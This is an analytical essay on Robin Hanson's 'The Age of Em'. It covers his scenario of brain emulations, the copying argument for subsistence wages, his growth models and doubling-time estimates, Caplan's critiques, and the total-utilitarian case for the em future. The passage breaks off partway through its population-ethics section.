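# Robin Hanson's emulation economy: a far future governed by markets, and the dispute over what it shows

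## The emulation economy and the three ways of reading it

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular scanned brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet made one of a human. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) supposes that somebody will within roughly a century, that copying the result will be cheap, and that the copies will then take over most paid work. He calls a person in this form an "em", and describes how ems would cool their cities, what they would earn, how they would find partners, and why they would probably still swear. The book gives the most detailed account of a far future based on market economics, and its readers disagree sharply over what it shows.

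Hanson came to economics late. He earned master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago, then worked for nine years as a programmer in research jobs, at Lockheed and at NASA. He was 34 and had two young children when he left to start a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology. He described the move to David Wescott as a "heroic Hail Mary pass" (*Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?*, 2016). He is now an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. His official university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, says he was also a research associate of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, until the institute closed in 2024. Outside futurism, Hanson is best known for his early work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as probability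 estimates. Wescott adds that Hanson, like much of his department, leans libertarian.

### Ems, clans and spurs

Hanson compares brain emulation to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can rewrite the software from scratch, which requires understanding it, or can write an emulator, a program that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the software unchanged. Hanson told Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that brain emulation would take the second approach. Engineers could do it without a theory of how thinking works, but they would need a model of how each type of brain cell handles signals, a scan showing where the cells are and how they connect, and a computer powerful enough to run the emulation.

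Hanson mostly leaves to others the question of whether such a model would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. His economics requires only that the em behave much like the original. "One might talk with it, and convince it to do useful jobs," he writes in the book's *Introduction*. Because an em is software, whoever controls the hardware can copy, archive, pause or erase it, or run it faster or slower. Hanson assumes that nobody can do much beyond that, because brains remain poorly understood in his scenario. Apart from a limited set of tweaks, ems keep human minds, with human moods, friendships and ambitions.

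Copying creates clans and spurs, which have no close equivalent today. A clan is all the ems copied from one original human. Its members share a personality and a past up to the moment of copying, and Hanson expects them to trust one another more than family members do now. He also expects clans to negotiate wages, take legal responsibility for what their members do, and coach individual ems using the experience of millions of near-identical lives. A spur is an em copied to do one short task, typically lasting one to a few hours, and then ended or retired to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks ems would get used to this. He expects an em about to split off a spur to ask "Do I want to remember this?" and not to think of the spur's end as a death.

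A subsistence wage only just covers what a worker needs to keep going. For most farmers in history that meant food, clothing and shelter, but for an em it means mainly computer hardware, energy and cooling. An em on this wage is poor in that it has to work hard to pay for its existence, though it need never feel hunger, cold or physical pain. Economists call a population Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, when it grows faster than output until income per head falls to subsistence. Hanson's ems are Malthusian because copying an em is much quicker than raising a child.

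### The baseline scenario

Hanson says much more about the settled em economy than about the upheaval that produces it. Many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a few tall, hot, densely packed cities on Earth. Racks of computer hardware fill about half of each city's volume, and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. The pipes draw in rivers of iced water, and the waste heat drives hot winds up into the clouds. Most ems see little of this because they work and relax in virtual reality, where the same city may have sunlit spires and broad green boulevards.

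Speed shapes life in this economy more than anything else. Hanson estimates that ems could run at anywhere from a millionth to a million times human speed, with cost rising in proportion. The typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human. For the minority with robot bodies, a faster mind needs a smaller body, and at a thousand times human speed a comfortable body is about two millimeters tall. Fast minds also notice delays that humans would miss. Two ems running at that speed can hold a natural conversation in virtual reality only if their computers are within about 15 kilometers of each other, which is one reason the cities are so dense.

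Most ems belong to clans descended from the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. Hanson compares their ability and drive to those of Olympic medalists, billionaires and heads of state. They work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. At any moment, most of them are spurs. Ems that last longer are most productive after between 50 and a few hundred years of experience. After that, their minds become less flexible, younger ems outcompete them, and they end or retire to a slow speed that costs very little to run.

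Hanson guesses that the em economy would double about every month and that the whole era would last only a year or two by the calendar. He does not claim to foresee what comes after it. A typical em would experience a thousand years in each calendar year, so the era would seem to its inhabitants to last for millennia. The same speed rules out space travel, because a seven-month flight to Mars would feel like almost six centuries.

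Biological humans are marginal here. They cannot compete for wages, and they live far from the em cities, on returns from what they own in the em economy. Hanson told Paula Klein in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that humans are collectively rich and quickly get richer. He also urged people to make sure beforehand that they hold assets or insurance, and the picture is reassuring only if they do.

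Hanson treats the ems as the start of a fourth era, after foraging, farming and industry, three eras that grew at very different rates. He sees the present as the unusual period and calls it a "dreamtime", a short stretch in which wealth has grown faster than population and people are rich enough to keep habits, above all small families, that selection would otherwise eliminate. Nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until about two centuries ago, lived close to subsistence. He expects humans' distant descendants to live that way again unless some government regulates reproduction on a vast scale, and the ems in his scenario take a large step toward subsistence. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin, calling the extrapolations from past eras "clearly fantastic predictions" that rest on a handful of data points.

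### The market as a stated assumption

Hanson calls this a baseline scenario, meaning a single self-consistent picture built from chosen assumptions, from which he and others can work out variations. He picks each assumption because he thinks it is the most likely or because it is simple enough to reason from. One example, from the chapter summary in *The Age of Em*, is that "markets are usually assumed to be competitive with low regulation". Hanson states the economic order he assumes, so readers can dispute it, while much writing about the far future counts planets and populations without stating one.

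Hanson's book assumes competitive markets with little regulation, partly as a convenience and partly as a prediction about politics. He told Fitch that low regulation was a simplification of the kind theorists normally make, like looking for lost keys under the lamppost because the light is there. But he also thinks it is realistic. Governments could in principle stop the flood of copies, but only with strong global coordination and close surveillance, and he doubts they would manage either. It matters a good deal to the later argument whether the assumption rests mainly on convenience or on this prediction.

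Hanson also puts the chance that the picture will come true as drawn at less than one in a thousand. His more serious claim, as Wescott reports it, is a conditional estimate that the analysis would usefully inform about 30 percent of possible futures. That estimate is much harder to check, because "usefully inform" could cover a lot.

### From the 1994 essay to the 2018 paperback

Hanson (1994), *If Uploads Come First*, published the first version of the scenario in *Extropy*, a magazine for people who hoped to use technology to escape the limits of human biology. He then wrote "upload" where he now writes "em". The argument depends on the assumption in the title, that designing an intelligent machine from scratch would prove so hard that engineers would learn to copy brains first. The paper already outlines most of his later book, including families of copies, whole teams copied together,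 falling wages, and ordinary people living off their capital. It also includes tiny bodies. Hanson worked out a body 7 millimeters tall for a mind running 260 times faster than a human's, and the book uses the same proportion to get two millimeters for a mind running a thousand times faster.

The tone differs, however. The essay ends with Hanson advising readers to accept uploads, or at worst to tax them, and arguing against trying to delay or segregate them. He also wanted work on the technology to speed up, because he thought a later transition would be more sudden and more unequal. The book saves some policy recommendations for its last part, but Hanson says there that he is mainly trying to foresee what will happen, not to say what should.

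In September 1998, while he was a health policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, Hanson (1998) announced a formal treatment, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on a mailing list. He later retitled it *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, and economists usually cite it with the date 2001. The revised paper uses a standard growth model to show how machines that can replace workers might speed up growth about tenfold while wages fall along with the price of computers. It covers both uploads and artificial intelligence. Its equations don't depend on scanning a brain, so this part of the case can hold even if emulation never arrives.

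Oxford University Press published the book in June 2016. Hanson had sent a draft to some 500 academics and other readers, and he arranged more than 75 talks to promote the book. His account of the technology draws heavily on a 2008 report on whole brain emulation by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at the Oxford institute. His own contribution was the social science. He organized the book by discipline, from physics and engineering through economics and business to sociology and psychology, and he admits that it reads more like an encyclopedia than a story.

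A revised paperback followed in June 2018, with 18 percent more text and 42 percent more citations. The book's website lists four new sections. Hanson's blog post *Age of Em Paperback* lists slightly more, including "Slavery", on a question that had troubled many readers, and "Foom", slang for an artificial intelligence that improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. Some people wanted to know whether Hanson loves or hates the em world. In the same post, he declined to say outright, because critics could then claim that he had bent the analysis to reach the conclusion he wanted.

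### Forecast, good future, warning

Two terms from moral philosophy recur in the argument over the book. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, so longtermists have reason to care what the future would look like if nobody steered it. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, so many modest lives can outweigh fewer, better ones. A trillion overworked ems who are still glad to exist are an awkward and unusually concrete test case for that view.

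Some readers take the scenario as a forecast and think something like it would probably happen, given cheap copying and competition. Others see it as a good future because an enormous number of ems would find their lives worth living, and Hanson himself leans this way, though he is reticent about it. Bostrom and the blogger Scott Alexander treat it as a warning that unchecked competition could eliminate much of what people care about. Critics on the left object that Hanson presents a market order, which people made and could change, as if it were a law of nature.

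## The case for it as a forecast: how copying would push wages down to running costs

Hanson's forecast describes what he expects if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. Most of it depends on his claim that once people can copy minds cheaply, wages will fall until they barely cover the cost of running a mind. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, is one of his harshest critics but accepts this claim. Caplan thinks the Malthusian model has failed badly for biological humans for centuries, but he writes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016) that it would finally apply in a world of copied minds.

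### One willing lawyer

Hanson first made this argument in his 1994 essay. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether the world should contain more people like her. Someone offers to pay to have her copied. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That would require the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it started with, to cover some minimum standard of living.

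The copy could start in debt. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, a lender can pay for the copy's computer and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. Hanson notes in a footnote that the deal might be more like a joint investment, with the lender sharing the risk. Borrowing means the lawyer's own savings no longer limit how many copies she can make.

She may enjoy having copies of herself around, but she will dislike competing with them for work, and she will stop making more once the expected income is too low for another to be worthwhile to her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn 1,000 a month, repaying the hardware loan takes 100, and she wants another 50 to live on. She and her copies will add lawyers until the wage has fallen to 150. If a second capable lawyer wants only 20 on top of the loan, that lawyer's copies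 will keep adding more after the first lawyer's have stopped, and the wage will fall to 120. The first lawyer, her copies and most of the people who practiced before will then have to take less than they wanted or leave the trade. There will be more contract lawyers than ever, and a large share of them will be copies of one person.

Wages would still fall to running costs if most uploads refused to be copied, as Hanson allows they might. His argument requires only a few uploads who are both capable and willing, provided there are too many of them to conspire successfully to keep wages high. The argument is powerful because it assumes so little about the typical upload. But it does assume that nobody forcibly stops the copying, so it depends a good deal on whether governments could.

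The copies also don't need to be better lawyers than the humans they replace. Replying to a critic of the essay some years later, Hanson wrote that his main argument was that uploads would be much cheaper, not more capable.

The essay describes several obstacles to copies taking over jobs. People learn most jobs by watching co-workers, and the first uploads would have few co-workers of their own kind. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A large family of copies thinks alike, which is a drawback in creative trades. It may help in fields like contract law, where a thousand interchangeable lawyers can build a single reputation. If no upload knows a trade, somebody can take out a larger loan to make copies who will learn it, as long as the wage covers the cost of learning as well as the hardware.

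### Selection for those who accept less

The argument so far assumes that people's preferences are fixed, in which case copying would stop early. Hanson concedes that few people today who would make productive uploads are willing to work for subsistence pay. The population would reach what he calls a values limit, where almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage.

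He expects selection to remove that limit. The uploads who multiply are those who still think another copy is worth making, and a copy shares its original's outlook far more reliably than a child shares a parent's. The typical upload soon descends from one of the few people who would accept the least. Lenders speed this up because they want to be repaid, and the safest borrowers are capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Hanson also mentions cruder methods, such as trying the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, on a mind and rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until something works. He doesn't advocate this and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

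The remaining limit on how far wages can fall is subsistence. At some point, a poorer life lowers an upload's output so much that the upload can no longer afford even that life.

In the long run, Hanson expects the most successful lineages to be those that earn the highest return on what they invest in copies, skills and leisure. Uploads who make copies just because they like having lots of them become numerous for a while, then lose both wealth and numbers. Uploads who are too reluctant to copy themselves also lose out. "Frills" that don't pay for themselves disappear, but leisure that makes a worker more productive survives, so selection would not favor the most miserable existence possible.

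This part of the case is weaker than the argument about wages. Selection among the people already scanned could be very quick, because it only requires copying some more than others. Producing people more accommodating than any of them would be slower. As Hanson says, further change would depend on how far people's values can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances, and he assumes throughout that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them.

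### What the wage has to cover

Hanson gave a more exact version of the wage floor while he was still writing the book, in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* In his account the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of these costs:

- the cost of renting and running enough computer hardware for one em
- the cost of training an em for that job, divided by the number of trained copies
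- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hardware for one em's whole career in a job costs 100, that training the first em costs 1,000,000, and that employers then run 100,000 copies of it. Each copy has to recover 10 of the training cost, so the floor on its career pay is 110 before any extra payoff. If every worker needed separate training, as humans do, the same job would have to pay 1,000,100.

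The extra payoff addresses a problem familiar from software, which costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. Once two clans have each spent a million on training, either can undercut the other at any wage above 100, and if the wage falls to 100, neither recovers its million. A clan that expects this won't train for the job unless it also expects to earn more. If only one clan has the skill, it can charge as much as buyers will pay. Hanson noticed this in 1994, when he suggested that some families of copies might control prices by centralizing decisions about how many copies to make.

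By the same arithmetic, pay can be well above hardware cost in some jobs. If the economy needs only 1,000 workers with that million-unit training, each has to earn back 1,000 of the training cost, and the wage floor rises to 1,100. The extra money goes to whoever paid for the training, not to the em.

Employers can also reduce hardware costs. An em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies a computer all day. A spur who works eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour worked, which is why Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. Running ems faster doesn't lower the wage floor, because Hanson measures wages by work done rather than time spent, and a mind at double speed does twice the work in an hour but needs about twice the hardware.

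Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 humans had been scanned and about 1,000 useful tweaks to emulated minds were available, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and its supporting utilities. A thousand people is about one in every eight million now alive, so enough people could be scanned even if nearly everyone declined.

A factor of four allows higher wages than the word "subsistence" suggests. An em whose hardware costs 100 could earn nearly 400. *Book review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, asks whether Hanson meant wages 1 percent above subsistence or 50 percent, and complains that short summaries would hide the difference. That difference matters a great deal to anyone judging em lives. A commenter under the review, evidently Hanson, admits that he should have been clearer and guesses that 10 percent is typical. This is compatible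 with the factor of four, because an em may earn several times its hardware cost and owe most of the difference for its training.

Pay would also become much more equal. Skilled people earn more today because they are scarce, but a skilled em would be as easy to copy as any other. In a passage that Caplan reproduces, Hanson says wages would still compensate for training but hardly at all for being clever, healthy or good-looking. If firms now hire fewer lawyers than janitors partly because lawyers are expensive, firms in the em economy would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Hanson adds that equal wages do not imply equal wealth.

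That passage also states the assumptions that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings and that ems have not organized to avoid competing with one another. The 1994 argument gives good reason to expect the willingness but covers organization much less. Clans whose members trust one another and negotiate wages together seem well placed to organize.

### A growth model with workers that factories can make

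Hanson's growth paper reaches the same conclusion about wages from a different direction, and without supposing anything about the preferences of uploads. It takes the textbook Solow-Swan model of economic growth and changes it as little as possible. Output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where Y is the amount the economy produces, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is every other kind of capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α at 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labor raises output by about a quarter of 1 percent. Hanson sets the exponents to add up to less than one, so that doubling every input less than doubles output.

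His change is to let labor come from two sources:

L = H + U

H is human labor, and U is labor by machines intelligent enough to take a human's place, for example by doing an accountant's job. M includes ordinary computers, which make human workers more valuable, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant.

An investor who buys a computer can put it to ordinary use or run a machine worker on it. Suppose the computer's price is P, the interest rate is I, and computer prices fall at a rate c. To be worth buying, the computer must earn (I + c)P a year in either use, which covers the interest and the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. While human wages are lower than that, nobody builds machine workers. Once P has fallen far enough, investors build them until a machine worker earns no more than an ordinary computer. From then on, this arbitrage keeps the wage equal to (I + c)P. If I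 and c stay constant, the wage falls at the same rate as P. If computers halve in price every two years, wages after ten years are a thirty-second of what they were.

Humans earn that wage too, because in this model machine and human workers are interchangeable. Hanson points out that the wage could fall below what a human needs to survive if machines need less. The result is the same whether somebody owns the machine or the machine is a free worker paying off a debt.

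The model also yields a rate of growth. Write g for the growth of output, a for the growth of technology and h for the growth of the human population. Before anyone builds machine workers,

g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards,

g = (a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. He assumes that population grows by 1.5 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35 percent. In the first formula, the numerator is then 2.07 percent and the denominator 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. In the second, the numerator is 10.4 percent and the denominator 0.23, so the economy grows by 45 percent a year and doubles in 18 months.

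The tenfold jump has two causes. First, the fall in computer prices used to act on an input with an exponent of 0.02 and now acts on inputs with a combined exponent of 0.27, which makes the numerator five times larger. Second, the economy can now manufacture labor, so output feeds back into making more of it, which roughly halves the denominator. On the same numbers, the labor force doubles about every ten months, much faster than output. Output per worker therefore halves every two years, which is the Malthusian condition.

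The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machine workers, Hanson's main case | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay exclusively human, with a labor exponent of 0.05 | 27 months |
| All exponents 20 percent higher, initial growth unchanged | under 6 months |
| Machine workers, but computer prices stop falling | 16 years |

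Hanson works out every case except the last, which follows from setting c = 0 in his second formula. In the case with exclusively human jobs, people want to be served by a real human, perhaps for status, and human wages keep rising with world output.

The last row shows how much of the predicted boom depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the economy with machine workers would grow no faster than the one Hanson started from. Wages would stop falling too, but they would remain tied to the cost of a machine. The claim about low wages is therefore more secure than the claim about fast growth, because it requires machine workers that are cheap to make, while explosive growth in this version of the model also requires them to keep getting cheaper at the same pace.

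Hanson calls his estimates conservative because he holds the pace of technical progress fixed and assumes diminishing returns to all inputs taken together. Without diminishing returns, an economy that builds its own workers could sustain rapid growth even at constant computer prices. But the model also assumes that every new machine is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it and that no machine ever wears out, simplifications that make the estimates less conservative.

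Later work supports the general direction of Hanson's forecast. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed several strands of growth theory and found robust support for the claim that growth would rise sharply if production were fully automated, so that machines could make more machines.

### Why wages have risen so far

Machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, yet wages in industrial countries have risen. Hanson explains this by treating the economy as many jobs that each make the others more valuable. A machine that takes over one job lowers the pay of the workers who did it and raises the pay of workers in the remaining jobs. As long as machines do only a small share of the work, the gain outweighs the loss.

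Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, compares this to a landscape. Tasks where humans have the greatest advantage are high ground, tasks machines do better are under the sea, and the water rises as machines improve. Mass-produced cars, for example, displaced saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. If the water reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods a huge number of jobs at once. Hanson expects brain emulations to produce such a plateau, because an emulated person should be about as good as a human at most things.

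In the formal version, Hanson supposes that the human advantage over machines is three times greater in a job three-quarters of the way up the scale than in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three-quarters in only four years. The model therefore predicts a long history of rising wages before machines take over most types of job, so such a history offers little reassurance about wages afterwards.

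### From eighteen months to one month

The book settles on a doubling time of one month, which means the economy would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. Even doubling every 18 months would be extraordinary. The main case of the growth model comes nowhere near monthly doubling, and Hanson reaches that figure in two other ways.

One of Hanson's estimates starts from factories. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in his *Book Review* (2016), he says that a machine shop today can make machines equal in quantity, variety and value to its own in about one to three months. Hanson also cites a 3D printer that could make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, the printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. He concludes that present manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

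Existing factories can't make workers, so the economy doesn't double at that speed. A firm that doubles its machines in three months still has to find people to run them, and people take about two decades to raise and train. In the em economy, factories also make the hardware that workers run on. Hanson names this as the main reason for faster growth, ahead of stronger competition and the greater importance of computers. He doesn't think the speed of em minds would contribute much, and he lists the claim that it would as one of the myths about growth.

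Hanson also argues from history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fits estimates of total world output over two million years with a few periods of steady growth. In the version he prefers, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, about every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years, which he attributes to the shift to industry being incomplete. Output grew more than a hundred times faster under farming than under hunting, and more than a hundred times faster again under industry. If another jump of similar size occurs, the next economy should double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

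That looks far more precise than it is. The series has 54 data points, and those for most of human history derive from guesses about population. Hanson also fitted the same data by adding together four growth curves, and this matched the record almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. But the second fit gives possible doubling times for the next era of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, a range from 18 days to four years. The forecast therefore depends more on the choice between two nearly equal fits than on anything in the data.

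In the popular version, printed in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson claims that an economy doubling every 15 years would double in a week to a month if it sped up by a factor of 60 to 250. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The shorter range fits only if the starting doubling time is about 6.3 years, as in the preferred fit.

In the method's favor, when Hanson applied it using only data up to 1900, he estimated almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years. But he got the timing wrong, and would have predicted 22-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. In the abstract of a later version, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days, and the evidence supports little more than that.

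### Caplan on bottlenecks

Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), he grants that the point about factories has some superficial appeal, but objects that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone could be enough to prevent such growth. Even the friendliest governments put many obstacles in the way of new technology, especially when it threatens people in power. Natural resources and good locations run short. If ems are bad at any crucial task, biological humans will have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan also sees no value in extrapolating from past eras. He argues that almost all fantastic claims are false, so this one starts with a probability near zero, and two flimsy arguments cannot raise it much. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

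In *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016), Hanson replies that the same reasoning could have been used to rule out farming and industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people overcame them. He expects regulation and other frictions to delay the em economy too, and says his book is mostly about what happens after they are overcome. The first city or nation to overcome them might quickly dominate the world, so there is a strong incentive to try. Hanson thinks Caplan's near-zero starting probability comes from intuition, and suspects Caplan would have been just as dismissive of manned flight in 1850.

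Hanson is more convincing than Caplan on whether growth could accelerate greatly. Growth has sped up enormously before, and Caplan offers no reason why it could not do so again. But Hanson's reply gives little support for the figure of one month, because the fact that earlier societies got past their bottlenecks doesn't show how fast an economy can grow once it gets past the next ones.

More recent estimates allow a better test, although they concern AI and robots, not ems. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) attempts a fuller estimate, using official US tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It assumes that robots and computers replace all human workers, and calculates how fast the whole system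 could reproduce itself. This covers much of what Hanson's machine shop leaves out, including the production of steel, electricity and buildings.

The economy doubles in about 1.2 years if factories run around the clock with realistic downtime, or in nine months with no downtime, after allowing for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays. People would presumably want to consume some of the output, which raises the figures to 2.2 and 1.2 years on one set of assumptions about saving. Part 3 of the series redesigns production for a world of nearly free labor, partly by reviving methods from as far back as 1947 that used more workers and less machinery. It estimates a doubling time of four to eight months and concludes that existing or past methods can't go much faster.

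Delay is a large part of the reason. If a new factory takes three months to come into use, an economy that doubles every month grows eightfold in the meantime, so its factories have to be eight times as productive as they would need to be without the delay. Hanson anticipates some of this, with modular buildings that go up quickly and equipment that isn't expected to last. Smaller machinery might also help, and would suit an economy whose robot bodies are millimeters tall. An engineer commenting on Part 3 roughly estimated that shrinking most industrial machinery to a fifth of its size would cut the doubling time to about five weeks, though nobody has built such machines.

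Computer chips could limit ems more than AI. Some readers of the series suggested that chip production would hold back the whole economy, and were told that chips account for only a small share of the capital such an economy needs. That is true for AI systems that match human performance on modest hardware. A program that imitates each cell of a brain might need far more computing for the same work, which would make chips a much larger share of the capital.

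These estimates count against Caplan's guess that growth would not even double. They also imply much slower growth than Hanson's one-month doubling time, unless technology improves substantially. They don't address Caplan's point about zoning, because Part 3 assumes that advanced AI would eliminate regulatory delay entirely. Considering only physical limits, a doubling time between several months and two years seems much easier to defend than one month. Most of what Hanson says about wages would still hold at that slower pace, since it requires the supply of workers to grow faster than the demand for them, which could happen even if both grew much more slowly.

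### How confident Hanson is

Hanson expects the book's analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 percent without that condition. Alexander credits him with avoiding explicit overconfidence, but finds the amount of detail odd given these figures.

If the analysis is useless whenever the assumptions fail, the two numbers imply that Hanson put the chance that the assumptions hold at about one in three. The assumptions include that engineers can emulate a brain, that nobody will learn to usefully reorganize emulated minds, and that other kinds of AI will still be less than halfway to human abilities when the first ems arrive.

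## The case for it as a good future: Hanson's own valuation

Hanson claims expertise on whether the em economy is likely, but not on whether anyone should want it. When Caplan, writing for the economics site Econlib (2016), asked about his values, Hanson replied that the book presents him as "an expert on facts, not on values", and that his values should have no bearing on how good the book is.

He held to this even when interviewers invited him to do otherwise. Fitch closed their conversation by asking for a persuasive case for embracing the em future "from a point of desire". Hanson compared himself to a traveler back from a foreign country, who can't expect listeners to love the place more than their own but might convince them that it is less bad than they thought. Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, asked him to describe his utopia. Hanson chose an intellectual world in which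 people judge work by its long-term benefit and accept arguments even when the conclusions are unpalatable. His utopia didn't include ems, though he said he would love to see their world.

### What the evaluation chapter says

Hanson evaluates this future in a late chapter of the book, starting from how people usually judge distant futures. He says they ask how warm and how moral the inhabitants are, and he thinks ems do well on both. Drawing on earlier chapters, he argues that employers prefer agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable workers, so those are the people who get copied. Most ems are also old in subjective years, and he expects older minds to lie less, commit fewer crimes and trust more. Whether that makes ems moral depends partly on the reader's politics, because they also care more than people now do about honor, hierarchy and religion, and less about sharing, leisure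 and variety.

Hanson then judges the em world by a utilitarian criterion, the number of creatures who find their lives worth living. He thinks it does well on this too, partly because productive people are, in his view, happier.

Later in the chapter, Hanson advises society, among other things, to speed up research on modeling brain cells. He expects the transition to ems to come with the least warning if cell models are the last required technology to arrive, so he may mainly want to make that transition smoother. But nobody who thought the em era was a disaster to put off as long as possible would give this advice.

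He has been more direct in online discussions. When someone asked him to compare the upload future with humanity carrying on without it, he said it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway. He expected the quality of life to be similar and said this sounded good to him.

### Four premises

Put together, the argument needs these premises:

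1. Ems are conscious, and their welfare counts as human welfare does.
2. A life on subsistence pay can be worth living.
3. There would be vastly more em life than human life.
4. Welfare adds up across lives, so a world with more good lives in it is better.

Hanson says he takes no position on consciousness, and Caplan accuses him of only pretending to be neutral. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that a book that kept replacing "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans would be unreadable. That is a fair defense of his wording, but it doesn't support the evaluation chapter, because if ems feel nothing, they have no welfare to count.

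The premise about numbers is the easiest to support, given the scenario. A trillion ems running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand trillion subjective years each calendar year. Eight billion humans live through eight billion, so the ems would have about 125,000 times as much experience. Subjective time seems a better measure here than a count of creatures, since it would be odd to count each short-lived spur as a whole life.

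Much more depends on whether these lives are good. In Hanson's scenario, ems are free from hunger and pain, look good, and live in beautiful virtual surroundings. Artificial lovers are freely available, which guarantees everyone at least a tolerable romantic life. Ems usually have a right to suicide, so they could end a life that became unbearable.

Some readers argued in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that competition would take the comforts away, because ems who cared about pleasant surroundings would lose out to ems who cared only about the job. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied that the surroundings could not be too distracting but could still be luxurious. This seems right about surroundings, since a sunlit virtual office need cost little more than a gray one. It is less reassuring about comforts that take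 time, because an em's time is what costs money.

In a passage Caplan quotes in his Econlib review, Hanson also says it is "worth remembering" that subsistence is the historical norm. Caplan asks how a middle-class American parent would feel if told that their child faced the same fate as almost every animal that ever lived. Hanson replies that "worth remembering" does not mean "don't worry".

The fact that subsistence was normal supports Hanson only if we also judge that most of those past lives were worth living, and he has pressed critics on this point. He argues that anyone who thinks otherwise should wish that most of their ancestors had never existed. One critic replied that he wanted those lives to have been better, and did not want more of them. That position is coherent, but it rejects the premise about adding up welfare without disputing the one about subsistence.

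Evidence from people who are poor now is mixed. Hanson has answered briefly on his blog that poor people do smile. An essay from Brookings, the Washington research institute, reports that people in Afghanistan are as happy as Latin Americans and 20 percent more likely than Cubans to smile in a day. But the essay offers this as a sign that people can adapt to almost anything, including crime and corruption. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) finds that people living in poverty do not share some outsiders' romantic view of it. Both findings can be true, because people can smile often and still rate their lives as bad. Neither transfers easily to ems, who would have low incomes without the hunger and disease that usually come with poverty.

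The claim that productive people are happier is weaker support. Highly productive people today tend to be well paid and admired. In the em economy almost everyone is that productive and no one gets the extra pay, so some of the happiness might disappear too.

Even so, Caplan finds the scenario attractive on its face. He complains in another Econlib post that Hanson describes it in lurid language, with humans "sidelined" and most people at subsistence, when in plain English the picture is "very bright". He mainly means the immense prosperity of biological humans.

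### Many modest lives against fewer rich ones

Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of welfare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding scores 0 and a very good human life scores 80. Ten billion humans at 80 give a total of 800 billion. A trillion ems at 2, whose lives are barely better than nothing, give two trillion, so total utilitarianism ranks their world higher even if they replace the humans entirely. In general, n lives at a low positive level w have a higher total than N lives at a high level W whenever n is greater than NW/w, so a large enough population can make up for any positive w, however small.

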